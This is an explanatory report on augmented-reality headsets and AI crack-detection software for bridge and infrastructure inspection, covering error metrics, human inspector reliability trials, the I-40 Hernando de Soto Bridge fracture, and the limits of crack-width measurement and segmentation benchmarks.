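# Augmented-reality and AI vision tools for construction and infrastructure inspectors: errors, trust and effect on inspection quality

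## Field inspection, AI vision tools and how their errors are counted

Infrastructure inspection is the periodic examination of bridges, railway track, buildings and other structures for damage or faulty work. Inspectors do most of it by eye, with a flashlight, a tape measure and a crack comparator (a card printed with lines of known width, which they hold against a crack). Researchers and engineering firms are now adding two technologies. *Computer vision* is software that extracts information from images, such as the outline of a crack. An *augmented-reality (AR) headset* displays virtual objects over the wearer's view of the real scene, so it can show that outline on the concrete itself. In most of these systems, a person checks and corrects the software's suggestions and makes the decisions, which engineers call *human-in-the-loop inspection*.

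These tools can make an inspection faster, less tiring or more accurate, but one gain does not guarantee the others. An inspector can finish in half the time, with less strain, and still record the wrong crack width.

### What inspectors do

US federal regulations require bridge inspectors to determine each bridge's condition, identify deficiencies and document the results (eCFR, *Inspection procedures*). For *Supplemental Data Collection and Processing for Bridge Safety Inspections*, Sarlo, Gabbard and colleagues (2025) shadowed inspectors at three bridges and a culvert and interviewed transportation staff around the country. A team usually has two members, who start from the previous report, about 20 pages of mostly narrative notes, and bring it to the site. One examines the structure and calls out findings while the other writes them down. They finish all elements of one kind, such as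 the concrete girders, before moving to the next.

For a crack in concrete, the team measures how much of the element's length is affected and the crack's maximum width. Many inspectors also note the crack's height. These measurements help determine a *condition state*, a grade from 1 (good) to 4 (severe). Back at the office, someone turns the notes and photographs into a digital report, then enters much of the same data into other software.

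Track inspectors cover more ground and decide faster. They work on foot or from a vehicle moving slowly enough for them to see the track structure (federal rule, copied at CustomsMobile). An inspector who finds a deviation from the standards must start remedial action immediately (rule reproduced in PocketLaw's *Visual track inspections*). The inspector signs a record that gives the location and nature of the deviation and the remedy (Federal Railroad Administration, *Inspection records*, 2002).

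Inspectors on building sites often compare new work with a plan, and a "defect" is a departure from that plan. For instance, before workers pour concrete, an inspector checks the spacing of the steel reinforcing bars (rebar), which the concrete will then hide. Sanei and Moreu (2026), in *Human-Augmented Reality Interaction in Rebar Inspection*, describe this task as difficult because the inspector stoops for long periods while mentally fitting a flat drawing onto a three-dimensional cage of steel.

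### How the software reaches the inspector

An augmented-reality headset displays the software's result over the inspector's view of the structure. In the system that Sarlo and colleagues built, the inspector photographs a crack with Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset, which sends the picture to a laptop over a local wireless network. Three to eight seconds later, the headset displays a line along the crack.

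A tablet or phone can show the same line on a photograph instead. The inspector then has to find the matching spot on the real girder, which is usually easy for a large crack but harder for a hairline one among dozens. Several US states already use tablets in place of paper forms, though Sarlo and colleagues note that many inspectors dislike the glare and having to carry them.

With drones, robots and fixed cameras, inspectors work away from the structure, reviewing images on a screen after software has marked them up. *Leveraging AI and remote sensor technology in transportation infrastructure management* describes how Collins Engineers combined AI-assisted defect detection with a navigable 3D model and mobile field tools for the Robert Street Bridge in Minnesota. The paper reports that this cut inspection hours by over 30%, but the figure measures only speed and comes from the firm's own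 project. Remote reviewers can judge only what the camera captured, whereas with the other two routes an inspector at the girder can step sideways, scrape off dirt or tap the concrete.

### Where the human stands

The same detector can give quite different results depending on when the person comes in.

In some tools, the inspector searches for defects first. In the Virginia headset application, the inspector touches the bridge at a defect, and the software then analyses a photograph of that spot. The software can speed up measurement, but it cannot find a crack that the inspector missed. After field tests in New Mexico, Gabbard and Sarlo came to favour a similar arrangement in *Bridge Inspection Using Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence*, in which the inspector guides the software and can bypass it.

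Alternatively, the software searches for possible defects and the person confirms or rejects them. Kim, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this with six people who drove a small robot around an enclosure hung with printed pictures of cracked and sound concrete. Each person had three minutes with plain video and three minutes with video on which the software drew green boxes around suspected cracks. Average accuracy rose from 60% to 90%. Mental demand fell from 7.8 to 3.2 out of 10 on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire for rating how demanding a task is. Frustration barely changed, from 5.0 to 4.8, and participants blamed false alarms and a short display delay. The result is encouraging, but the study had only six participants and used pictures of concrete. Each participant also gave just a total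 count of cracks at the end, so a false alarm counted as a crack could have offset a missed one.

A person can also correct the software's outlines. In one mode of the Virginia experiment, the software placed points at the ends of a crack, and the user could move them, add others and change the crack width. In another, the user placed the points, which snapped to the line the software had traced. In a fully automated mode, the user could only accept the result or retake the photograph.

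Much of this design goes back to Karaaslan, Bagci and Catbas (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Infrastructure Assessment Using Mixed Reality Systems*. They proposed a headset that continuously shows the inspector boxes around possible defects during a routine inspection. Once the inspector confirms a box, a second model performs *segmentation*, marking each pixel inside it as defect or intact surface. Working only inside the box leaves the model less background to mistake for damage. The inspector can then correct the defect's boundary or change the confidence threshold for displaying defects. In one of their images, the software missed an area of spalling (concrete that has broken away) at a threshold of 0.5 but showed it at 0.2. The system would store the inspector's corrections and use them to retrain the model. The paper supports the idea with example images, not a trial with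 inspectors, and the retraining has a weakness because a defect that both the software and the inspector miss produces no correction.

### Misses, false alarms and wrong sizes

To count errors, researchers need a *ground truth*, the best available record of which defects exist and how large they are. A *miss* is a real defect that goes unreported, such as a fatigue crack at a weld that neither the software nor the inspector detects. A *false alarm* is a reported defect that does not exist. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* that their detector's most common false alarm was a dark line on the steel.

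*Recall* is the share of real defects that an inspection finds. If a girder has 20 cracks and the software marks 16 of them, its recall is 80%. *Precision* is the share of reported defects that are real. If the software drew 40 boxes and only 16 of them marked real cracks, its precision is 40%.

Recall treats a crack the length of a fingernail and one the length of an arm as equal, which is of little use to an engineer who must decide whether a bridge is safe. Engineers therefore prefer *probability of detection*, the chance that an inspection method finds a defect of a given size under stated conditions. Kompanets and colleagues estimated it for their detector from 239 photographs of cracks in steel bridges. For each crack they recorded its length *a* in millimetres and whether the software hit or missed it, and then fitted a curve of the standard logistic form:

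PoD(*a*) = exp(−1.890 + 0.858 ln *a*) / [1 + exp(−1.890 + 0.858 ln *a*)]

The curve gives about 81% for a crack of 50 mm and 95% for one of 300 mm. An engineer can use such a curve to calculate the bridge's probability of failure, which is not possible with a single recall figure. However, the researchers took the ground-truth crack lengths from marks that inspectors had made on the steel, so every crack in the sample was one that a person had already found. The curve cannot show how the software performs on cracks that people overlook.

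An *unconservative error* makes a defect look smaller or less serious than it is. Karaaslan and colleagues, using limits from US guidance for bridge decks, class a crack narrower than 1.6 mm as minor and one wider than 3.2 mm as severe. If an inspector records a 3.5 mm crack as 1.5 mm, the crack still counts as found when recall is calculated, but it drops from severe to minor and may not be repaired. The opposite error, which makes a defect look worse than it is, leads to an unnecessary follow-up visit.

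Two further terms describe how people treat the software's output. *Over-reliance*, or automation bias, means accepting the output when it is wrong. For example, an inspector sees no box on a girder and moves on, missing a crack along its lower edge. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right. For example, an inspector who has dismissed a dozen boxes around water stains also dismisses the next box, which surrounds a crack.

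### An invented example: 10,000 image tiles

Detectors of this kind give each candidate a confidence score, and engineers choose the threshold above which a candidate becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Kompanets and colleagues set theirs at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gave a miss rate of about 10% and false alarms in 20% of the images. They argued that an undetected crack can endanger a bridge, while a person can easily remove a false alarm. That becomes harder as the number of false alarms per real crack rises. All 239 of their test photographs contained a crack, whereas most images from a real survey would not.

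In an invented example, a drone photographs a concrete bridge, and engineers cut the pictures into 10,000 tiles, of which 100 show a crack. The software has a recall of 90% and a *false-alarm rate* of 5%, meaning it flags 5% of the tiles without a crack.

| | Crack in the tile | No crack in the tile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the tile | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Software passes the tile | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
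| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alerts, 90 are real, a precision of about 15%. The low figure comes mostly from the rarity of cracks. If *p* is the share of tiles with a crack, then

precision = (recall × *p*) / [recall × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*)]

If 1,000 of the 10,000 tiles were cracked instead of 100, the same software would raise 900 true alerts and 450 false ones, for a precision of 67%. A bridge owner therefore cannot use precision from a test set full of cracks to predict precision on a bridge in fair condition. Overall accuracy is even less informative. With 100 cracked tiles, the software classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 correctly, or 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99%. Kompanets and colleagues cite an earlier study of concrete bridges in which an algorithm was about 90% accurate even though it mistook most surface irregularities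 for cracks.

The software has removed about 94% of the tiles, which saves the person checking the alerts a lot of time, but five or six of the remaining alerts are false for every one that is real. Inspectors face a similar problem without AI. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* observes that in ultrasonic testing most targets contain no flaw, yet the inspector has to stay alert for one. A checker who has rejected ten alerts in a row has some reason to expect the eleventh to be false too, which can lead to under-reliance.

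Having a person check the software's alerts is a good way to remove false alarms, but it cannot recover the ten missed cracks, which are among the 9,415 tiles that the software passed, about one in every 940. However careful the checker is, the final recall cannot exceed 90%, and it falls to 81% if the checker wrongly dismisses one in ten of the real cracks among the alerts. To find the missed cracks, someone would have to search the passed tiles, and a full search would use up most of the time that the software had saved.

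### Four sources of error

When an inspection report turns out to be wrong, the fault may lie with the software, the display, the human or the workflow.

Software errors are the misses, false alarms and poor outlines that come from the model itself, often because the new images differ from the images it was trained on.

Display errors arise after the software has finished its analysis. *Registration error* is the distance between a virtual mark and the real spot it belongs to, and *drift* is the growth of that error as the wearer moves. When Sarlo and colleagues tested existing ways of projecting results through the HoloLens 2, the marks landed two to four inches from their targets. At that distance, an accurately traced crack would appear on sound concrete, and an inspector might reasonably reject it. Their own projection method cut the offset to about 0.02 inches. Delay is also a display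 problem, as Kim's participants found while trying to steer.

Human errors include overlooking a defect, misreading a tape, and relying too much or too little on the AI. Inspectors make the first two often enough without any AI. Errors can also build up slowly as inspectors lose skill, which Bertovic, in *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, counts among the main challenges of AI-assisted testing. Inspectors who have lost skill are less able to catch the software's mistakes.

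Workflow errors come from how an organisation arranges the job. A drone route may skip the underside of a girder. A manager may tell checkers to open only the tiles the software flagged, so nobody catches the defects it missed. Manual copying is a common source of error in bridge inspections, where inspectors write notes on paper and staff later retype them.

Any of these causes can produce the same wrong entry. Suppose again that a 3.5 mm crack is recorded as 1.5 mm. The software may have traced only the narrow end of the crack, or the headset may have drawn the measuring mark beside it. The inspector may have noticed that the number looked low and accepted it anyway, or someone may have mistyped it at the office. More training images would help only with the tracing error.

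## How reliable bridge inspectors are without AI

To tell whether a tool improves inspection, an engineer needs to know how often inspectors make mistakes without it. Most of the evidence for bridges comes from two American trials in which working inspectors examined structures whose defects the researchers already knew. Outside these trials, inspectors overlooked a fracture in a bridge over the Mississippi for years.

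### Ratings and weld cracks on seven test bridges

The United States adopted national bridge inspection standards in 1971, but nobody comprehensively studied the reliability of visual inspection under them until the late 1990s. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001), Mark Moore and four colleagues describe a trial in which 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges, all with the same tools and instructions. Some bridges were in service in northern Virginia, and others stood on a stretch of the Pennsylvania Turnpike that had closed in 1968 and had received little maintenance since.

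Six of the tasks were *routine inspections*, in which each inspector gave a *condition rating* to the deck, the superstructure that carries it and the substructure (the piers and abutments). This rating scores a whole component from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), unlike the four-grade condition state, which describes a single element. On average, the inspectors gave the same component four or five different ratings. From this spread, the researchers predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. If a deck's average rating is 5, about one inspector in three would rate it below 4 or above 6. At the time, the federal government used these ratings to divide bridge money among the states, so the disagreement could affect funding as well as repairs.

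The ratings varied with some factors unrelated to the bridge, including the inspector's eyesight, fear of traffic and sense of being rushed. The researchers also doubted that the rating definitions were precise enough for consistent results.

Two further tasks were in-depth inspections, which are meant to find small, local defects. Although the inspectors had a lift to get close to the steel, only 3.9% of weld inspections correctly identified crack indications, according to the Federal Highway Administration's technical summary of the trial. Many in-depth inspections found nothing that a routine one would have missed. Inspectors who worked thoroughly were more likely to find defects, and those who noted small defects on one bridge tended to do so on others. Flashlight use and comfort with heights also appeared to affect whether inspectors found defects.

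Some inspectors may not have known which parts to examine most closely. When the researchers asked them about the bridge, many did not mention its *fracture-critical members*, the parts whose failure could bring down a span, or its fatigue-sensitive details. An inspector who does not recognise a fracture-critical member has little reason to spend longer on its welds.

The teams also estimated how much of a concrete deck had delaminated, meaning that layers had separated below the surface. Only 6 of 22 teams came within five percentage points of the researchers' figure.

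### Fatigue cracks at Purdue University

Moore's team recommended further research on which types and sizes of defect inspectors can be expected to find. Engineers at Purdue University later did this for fatigue cracks in steel, which grow as traffic repeatedly loads a bridge. *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) describes a frame the size of a small highway bridge, with steel specimens hanging about 25 feet above the ground. The team grew some cracks by loading specimens repeatedly and cut others at rivet holes with an electrically charged wire. The cracks were half an inch to 5⅜ inches long.

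Thirty inspectors from state and federal agencies and private firms took part. They worked outdoors from a man-lift, with wooden braces blocking part of their view as real bracing would. All saw the same specimens in the same order and were told to treat each hanging piece as fracture-critical. The first 11 also inspected the frame from the ground and examined specimens of *weathering steel*, which forms a protective layer of rust and needs no paint.

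| Inspection | Inspectors | Average share of cracks found |
|---|---|---|
| From the ground | 11 | 4% |
| Hands-on, weathering steel | 11 | 11% |
| Hands-on, painted steel | 30 | 65% |

Flanges completely hid some of the cracks from inspectors on the ground. One inspector spent over an hour on this part, found five cracks and reported 22 that did not exist. On weathering steel, six of the 11 inspectors found no cracks, and inspectors used a flashlight in 20 of the 21 successful detections. The 11% is probably too low for real bridges, because traffic keeps opening and closing a real crack, which leaves a fresh surface, whereas rust slowly covered the cracks in Purdue's motionless specimens. The researchers stopped using those specimens for that reason.

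The results for painted steel are the most useful baseline. This part of the course had 70 cracks on 147 specimens and took inspectors just over four hours on average. The typical inspector found 46 of the 70 cracks, the best found 60, and the worst found 22. False calls varied even more, from 14 to 268 per inspector, with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 67. The *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was therefore 74%.

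The inspectors reported 46 real cracks for every 90 false calls, an overall precision of about 34%. Campbell and colleagues counted a "possible crack" as a false call if there was no known crack at that spot, because each such report can lead to a follow-up test that costs money. Inspectors who made many false calls did not find more of the real cracks.

Longer cracks were easier to find. The inspectors detected 46% of those between half an inch and one inch long, and 91% of those between 5 and 5½ inches. The fitted curve reaches a 50% chance of detection at 1 inch and 90% at 5½ inches. Performance varied so much that the researchers could not put the usual 95% confidence limit on the 5½-inch figure. Three inspectors did no better on long cracks than on short ones, and without them the length at which the curve reaches 90% falls to 4½ inches.

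Detection also depended on where the crack was. All 30 inspectors missed a 3¼-inch crack along the edge of a weld, but 23 of them found the smallest crack on the course, a half-inch one at a rivet hole. At equal length, inspectors were about 16 percentage points more likely to find cracks at rivet holes than the other two types. A bridge owner who uses length alone to estimate the chance of detection will therefore overestimate it at some welds.

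On this curve, Purdue's inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting a crack 140 mm (5½ inches) long. The equation that Kompanets and colleagues fitted to their software detector gives the same chance at about 117 mm. The comparison is rough and doesn't show that the software is better, because its test photographs showed only cracks that people had already found, whereas Purdue's inspectors had to search a whole structure that included three cracks nobody found.

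### Which inspectors do better

Neither experience nor training identified the best inspectors. In a statistical model that also accounted for crack length and type, each additional year of experience lowered the chance of finding a crack by 0.2 percentage points, or about four points over 20 years. An extra hour on the inspection raised it by about the same amount. *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking* (2020), the journal article on the trial, reports significant correlations between detection and temperature, time spent, experience and training, but the full report describes them as slight. They are too weak for an employer to predict who will find 86% of the cracks and who will find 31%.

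Eyesight did not distinguish good inspectors from poor ones in the Purdue trial either, but every participant could read the smallest print on the test card, so the trial provides little evidence about inspectors with poor vision. In the survey for the 2001 study, only two states reported testing their inspectors' eyesight.

False calls followed a different pattern. Inspectors who used a tape measure made fewer, while those who worked for private firms, inspected in stronger wind or had taken a course on element-level inspection made more. The trial had only 30 people, so such patterns could easily reflect who happened to take part.

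Campbell and colleagues concluded that inspectors should pass a practical test and suggested several ways to score it. The simplest would require everyone to find 70% of the cracks, which the average participant would have failed to do. A graduated test would require them to find 50% of cracks under an inch, 65% of those between 1 and 3 inches, and 80% of longer ones. Examiners could also set standards by crack type, because a 1-inch crack in a critical weld can be more dangerous than a 3-inch crack elsewhere. They could also count false calls along with detections.

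An engineer comparing software with people faces the same choices. A detector that found 75% of Purdue's cracks would do better than the average inspector and worse than the best one. Whether it helped would depend on who was using it and whether it found the cracks that person tended to miss.

### How much measurements differ

The Purdue inspectors also recorded lengths for many of the cracks they found, measuring some with a tape and estimating others by eye. The lengths they recorded were on average 0.37 inches too short on the girder specimens, an unconservative error, and 0.51 inches too long on the welded cover plates.

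Some individual errors were much larger than these averages. The standard deviation was about 1.2 inches or more for both groups, on a course where the longest crack was under 5½ inches. Measurements at the rivet holes were far more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.32 inches.

Areas are harder to measure than lengths. Inspectors' area measurements often vary by more than 100%, according to Washer and colleagues (2020), cited by Sarlo and colleagues. This is partly because errors in length and width multiply. If an inspector overestimates both the length and width of a rectangular patch of damage by 20%, the calculated area is 44% too large. The inspector also has to decide where the damage ends, and the edge of a delaminated area is invisible from the surface.

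This variation complicates tests of measuring tools. If researchers treat one inspector's measurement as the ground truth, any disagreement with the software may be due to the inspector's error. Several independent measurements, or an artificial defect of known size, are a more reliable reference.

### The fracture on the Hernando de Soto Bridge

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 across the Mississippi between Arkansas and Memphis, Tennessee. Its two main spans are *tied arches*, in which a hollow steel girder along each side of the deck holds the ends of the arch together, as a string holds a bow. These tie girders are fracture-critical, and inspectors are supposed to examine them every year from within arm's reach.

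On May 11, 2021, inspectors from the engineering firm Michael Baker International saw a partly fractured tie girder while checking the I-40 bridge's cables. They called 911, and the authorities stopped traffic within hours. The bridge stayed closed for three months, and the repairs cost about $10 million, according to UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022).

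The official forensic investigation traced the fracture to the girder's manufacture. Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (2021), in *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, found two cracks that hydrogen had opened inside a weld. The longer one measured 8 inches and reached almost all the way through the side plate. The damage then spread in three sudden steps:

1. The first fracture stopped about 3/16 of an inch short of the outer surface, so nobody outside the girder could see it.
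2. The second broke through the outer surface.
3. The third cut the last 6½ inches of the side plate and continued into the top plate.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Non-Destructive Evaluation of Fracture Critical Members Fabricated from AASHTO M244 Grade 100* (2022) dates the second step to before 2016 and the third to after 2019. By this reconstruction, the side of the 32-inch-deep girder had a crack roughly two feet long during several annual inspections. Purdue's inspectors found about nine in ten cracks a quarter of that length, so small size cannot explain why inspectors missed it.

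Arkansas, which was responsible for inspections, put most of the blame on one inspector and dismissed him. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* reports that he said safety concerns about the inspection equipment had kept him from spotting the fracture, and that the state rejected this explanation. Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* quotes the state's own review, which also faulted his managers for failing to rotate the teams or to act adequately on employees' concerns about his work. According to the review, he had been responsible for this part of the bridge in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. A colleague who had never inspected it before did so in 2018 and also missed the crack. Inspection reports did not show who had examined which part.

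Repeated inspections give less protection than they seem to when inspectors' errors are not independent. If five inspectors each had a 65% chance of finding a crack, and their errors were independent, all five would miss it only about once in 190 cases (0.35⁵ ≈ 0.005). But if the same person skips the same spot every year, later inspections add almost nothing. Errors are also not independent when inspectors start from last year's report, because a clean report gives them no reason to look harder.

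An ultrasound test in 1982 had made matters worse. Tennessee's contractor recorded a minor one-inch flaw in the weld but missed the two large cracks a few inches away. UALR Public Radio quotes a Tennessee official who thought the contractor had tested too narrow a strip, unaware that a repair in the workshop had widened the weld. In 2011, the federal government recommended ultrasonic checks of such welds unless the owner had already verified them. The 1982 test counted as verification, so nobody repeated it.

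### An image of the crack that nobody acted on

A photograph that a kayaker took in 2016 from the river, 120 feet below, appears to show the fracture. A drone video from May 2019 shows it more clearly. Michael Baker International, whose inspectors discovered the fracture in 2021, had recorded that video.

The Arkansas Department of Transportation's *ARDOT Confirms Failure in Inspection Process and Vows to Increase Redundancies* (2021) explains that the firm was inspecting the cables and upper part of the bridge at the time, not the steel below. The girder was in the picture, but the firm was not assigned to examine it. The state's inspectors visited the bridge four months later and reported no problem with the girder.

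Crack-detection software might have flagged the girder in the 2019 video. To benefit from it, someone would have had to run it on the whole video, including parts unrelated to the cables, and the alert would have had to reach someone responsible for the girder. A detector that searched only the cables would have missed the fracture for the same reason the people did.

Arkansas responded by requiring a professional engineer to be on site during inspections of major bridges. In its *2021 Annual Report*, the Arkansas Department of Transportation also announced drones for all ten districts and for the teams that inspect large bridges. Drones can reach places that people can't easily reach, but the 2019 video suggests that the department will also need to decide who examines the footage and which defects they should look for.

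The Federal Highway Administration (2024) lists two bridges that closed after the Memphis bridge and also had old weld defects, the Jennings Randolph Bridge in 2023 and the Blue Mesa Bridge in 2024. In all three cases, the defects had probably been there since fabrication, and arm's-length inspections had missed them. Some may have been invisible from outside for much of that time, as the Memphis cracks were, so better eyesight or a better camera would not necessarily have found them sooner.

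### Why rare defects are easy to miss

Most welds that a bridge inspector examines are sound. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare than when it is common, even if it is equally visible. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and have observed it in laboratory tasks such as searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons.

People miss more defects when defects are rare, partly because they search for less time. An inspector who has checked several hundred sound welds expects the next one to be sound and may move on sooner. People also require more evidence before reporting a defect. On Purdue's course, which had 70 cracks, an average inspector made 90 false calls, and about one call in three was real. If the course had contained 7 cracks, and the inspector had kept the same detection rate and made the same number of false calls, only about one call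 in 20 would have been real. After enough wasted follow-up tests, the inspector would probably start to ignore faint lines, and a few of those would be cracks.

Because fatigue cracks are rare, inspectors also get little practice at finding them. Campbell and colleagues learned from their participants that most had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers, and they added a session to a Purdue course where inspectors can see and touch some. Inspectors get little feedback too, because one who misses a crack may not hear about it for years, if ever.

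Neither bridge trial measured the prevalence effect directly, which would require giving some inspectors a course with many cracks and others a course with few. At Purdue, everyone saw the same cracks. The gap between 3.9% in the 2001 trial and 65% at Purdue can't safely be attributed to the rarity of cracks, because the structures, cracks and instructions all differed. Purdue's inspectors knew that any specimen might be cracked, and there was nearly one crack for every two specimens, so their 65% is probably higher than the same people would achieve on an ordinary bridge.

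If software screened the images first, it would change how often the person checking them comes across a crack. In the earlier example of 10,000 image tiles, real cracks would be about 15 times more common among the flagged tiles than in the full set. Among the tiles the software did not flag, cracks would be about ten times rarer than in the full set, so a person searching those tiles for missed cracks would be more likely to overlook them.

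## Crack-detection software on test images and on real structures

Crack-detection software runs the same calculation on every photograph, so it does not become more likely to miss a crack after hours of sound concrete. Its mistakes have other causes, such as photographs taken from too far away or training images that look nothing like the bridge being inspected.

### From photograph to crack width

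Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Inspect Any Crack*, describe a program that turns a photograph of concrete into a crack width in millimetres. Programs of this kind work in roughly six steps:

1. The software loads the photograph and usually shrinks it or cuts it into tiles.
2. A neural network, trained on pictures in which people have marked the cracks, gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a crack.
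3. A threshold turns the probabilities into a *mask*, a black-and-white map of the crack. At a threshold of 0.5, a pixel with a probability of 0.6 counts as crack and one with 0.4 does not.
4. A clean-up step bridges short gaps in the mask and deletes specks of a few pixels.
5. A thinning step peels pixels off both sides of the crack until only its centreline, or *skeleton*, remains.
6. At each point on the skeleton, the software measures the distance to the nearest pixel outside the crack and doubles it to get the width in pixels. It then multiplies by the number of millimetres that one pixel covers.

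If the nearest edge is 4 pixels from the crack's centerline and each pixel covers 0.1 mm, the crack is 0.8 mm wide at that point. Errors in earlier steps affect this measurement. For example, pixels along a crack's edge tend to have middling probabilities, so lowering the threshold to catch more cracks also makes every crack look wider.

Networks are often better at locating a crack than at drawing its thickness. Sarlo and colleagues attribute this to the training images, because recording exact widths would require marking crack edges pixel by pixel, which is not feasible for large collections. For InspectAR, the headset application that inspectors tried in New Mexico, Gabbard and Sarlo therefore added a second method that converts the photograph to shades of grey and marks the darkest pixels. This preserves the crack's thickness but also marks many pixels that are not cracks, so the program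 takes the outline from the network and only the thickness from the grey image.

### Distance and pixel size

Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 3 metres of wall. Each pixel covers 0.75 mm, so a 0.3 mm crack, which American guidance classes as "fine" (one step above hairline), is only 0.4 pixels wide. It appears at best as a faint grey line, because each pixel blends the dark crack with the paler concrete beside it. Software may still detect the line, but it cannot measure the crack's width by counting pixels.

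The size of a pixel on the wall depends on the camera and the distance:

pixel size = *p* × *d* / *f*

Here *p* is the width of one pixel on the camera's sensor, *d* is the distance to the wall and *f* is the focal length of the lens. Either halving the distance or doubling the focal length would make the crack 0.8 pixels wide.

Rostami and colleagues tested the effect by photographing one crack, 1.5 mm wide at the point they measured, with a smartphone from 11 distances. The table gives five of their results. Its last two columns are the real and estimated widths divided by the pixel size.

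| Distance | Pixel size | Estimated width | Real width in pixels | Estimated width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.051 mm | 1.50 mm | 29 | 29 |
| 30 cm | 0.076 mm | 1.52 mm | 20 | 20 |
| 40 cm | 0.101 mm | 2.02 mm | 15 | 20 |
| 60 cm | 0.152 mm | 3.39 mm | 10 | 22 |
| 120 cm | 0.303 mm | 6.06 mm | 5 | 20 |

The estimates were almost exact up to 30 cm. At 60 cm, the software estimated more than twice the actual width, enough to move the crack from minor to severe under the bridge-deck limits that Karaaslan's team used. At 120 cm, the estimate was four times too large, and the mask had broken into four pieces.

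The camera seems to have been only part of the problem. At distances of 30 cm and more, the software kept drawing a band about 20 to 23 pixels thick, while the crack's actual width in the image fell from 20 pixels to 5. A crack 5 pixels wide is still visible in a photograph. One possible cause is that the researchers trained the network on images shrunk to 256 pixels a side, which blurs fine detail.

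The study recommends a pixel size of 0.08 mm or less. This limit comes from one crack, one phone and one network, so other combinations may need a different one. Meeting it on a large structure would also take many photographs. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide would cover only 32 cm of wall, and it would take about 88 to cover the same area as the single 3-metre picture, without allowing for overlap.

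In a second test, the researchers kept the phone 20 cm from ten other cracks and compared the software's measurements with a caliper's at 41 points. The average error was 7.33%. The software underestimated the width at six of the seven points that were 4 mm or wider, and it measured the widest, 7.6 mm, as 6.0 mm. Such errors make cracks look less serious than they are, although none was large enough to take a crack out of the severe class. At 20 cm, a person could also have held a crack comparator card against the concrete, so the test supports using the software to replace the card more than to measure cracks from a drone.

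### Overlap scores and why they suit cracks badly

Most researchers grade a mask by how well it overlaps with one that a person has drawn. *Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the pixels that both masks mark as crack by the pixels that at least one of them marks. The *Dice coefficient*, which for a mask is the same as the F1 score, gives the shared pixels double weight:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

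Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of crack pixels the software marked as crack, FP is the number of other pixels it marked as crack, and FN is the number of crack pixels it missed. Dice and IoU both run from 0 to 100%, and Dice is higher than IoU for any mask that is only partly right.

These scores work well for broad patches of damage. On a crack, a shift of one pixel can ruin them, as some invented cases show:

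| Real damage | Software's mask | IoU | Dice | Width error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 50 pixels wide | Right width, 1 pixel to the side | 96% | 98% | None |
| Crack 3 pixels wide | Right width, 1 pixel to the side | 50% | 67% | None |
| Crack 1 pixel wide | Right width, 1 pixel to the side | 0% | 0% | None |
| Crack 3 pixels wide | Centred, 5 pixels wide | 60% | 75% | 67% too wide |

For the 3-pixel crack, the mask with the wrong width gets the higher IoU. An engineer who chose software by IoU alone could therefore pick the program that measures crack width less accurately.

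*OmniCrack30k* (Benz and Rodehorst, 2024) uses a more forgiving score, the *centreline IoU*. It reduces both masks to their skeletons and accepts a match if the two lines are within a set distance, usually 4 pixels. On the paper's validation images, the same masks from the best model scored 16% with no tolerance, 38% with 1 pixel and 59% with 4 pixels. The centreline score is better for judging whether software found a crack, but it ignores the crack's width.

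### Public benchmarks

Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, shared collections of images in which people have already marked the damage. *dacl10k* (2023) covers bridge damage in general. It has 9,920 images with 110,533 outlines, about 11 per image, and groups its classes into concrete defects, general defects and objects.

OmniCrack30k is a crack-only dataset that Benz and Rodehorst built from 20 existing collections. It has 30,017 images of materials including asphalt, concrete, masonry and steel, with 4,582 set aside for testing. The best model in 2024 was nnU-Net, a general-purpose program known for winning medical-imaging contests, with an average centreline IoU of 64%. It beat six models designed for cracks, but unlike them, it had been trained on OmniCrack30k's training images.

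Later papers use the same test images but score the results differently. *Automated Monitoring of Cultural Heritage Artifacts Using Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested four versions of U-Net, a common neural network design. Rostami's team retrained the Segment Anything Model 2 (SAM2), which outlines objects of any kind.

| Best model | Year | Scores on the OmniCrack30k test images |
|---|---|---|
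| nnU-Net | 2024 | Centreline IoU 64% |
| U-Net with a ConvNeXt V2 Huge encoder | 2025 | Mean IoU 67%, Jaccard index 79%, Dice 87% |
| SAM2 Large, retrained on cracks | 2026 | IoU 52%, Dice 68% |

The table cannot show which model is best. "Jaccard index" is another name for IoU, yet the 2025 model scores 67% on one and 79% on the other, presumably because the researchers averaged them differently. Likewise, the lower 2026 figures do not mean the software has become worse.

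Training on crack images made SAM2, a general model, much more accurate at finding cracks. Without it, the smallest version reached a Dice score of at most 13% on Road420, a set of 420 road images. After training on OmniCrack30k, which did not include those images, it reached 68%. The researchers adjusted only about 30,000 of the model's 39 million parameters, so the retraining took little computation. The largest version was more accurate on OmniCrack30k but processed about three images a second, compared with ten for the smallest, a difference that matters if the program has to run on a drone.

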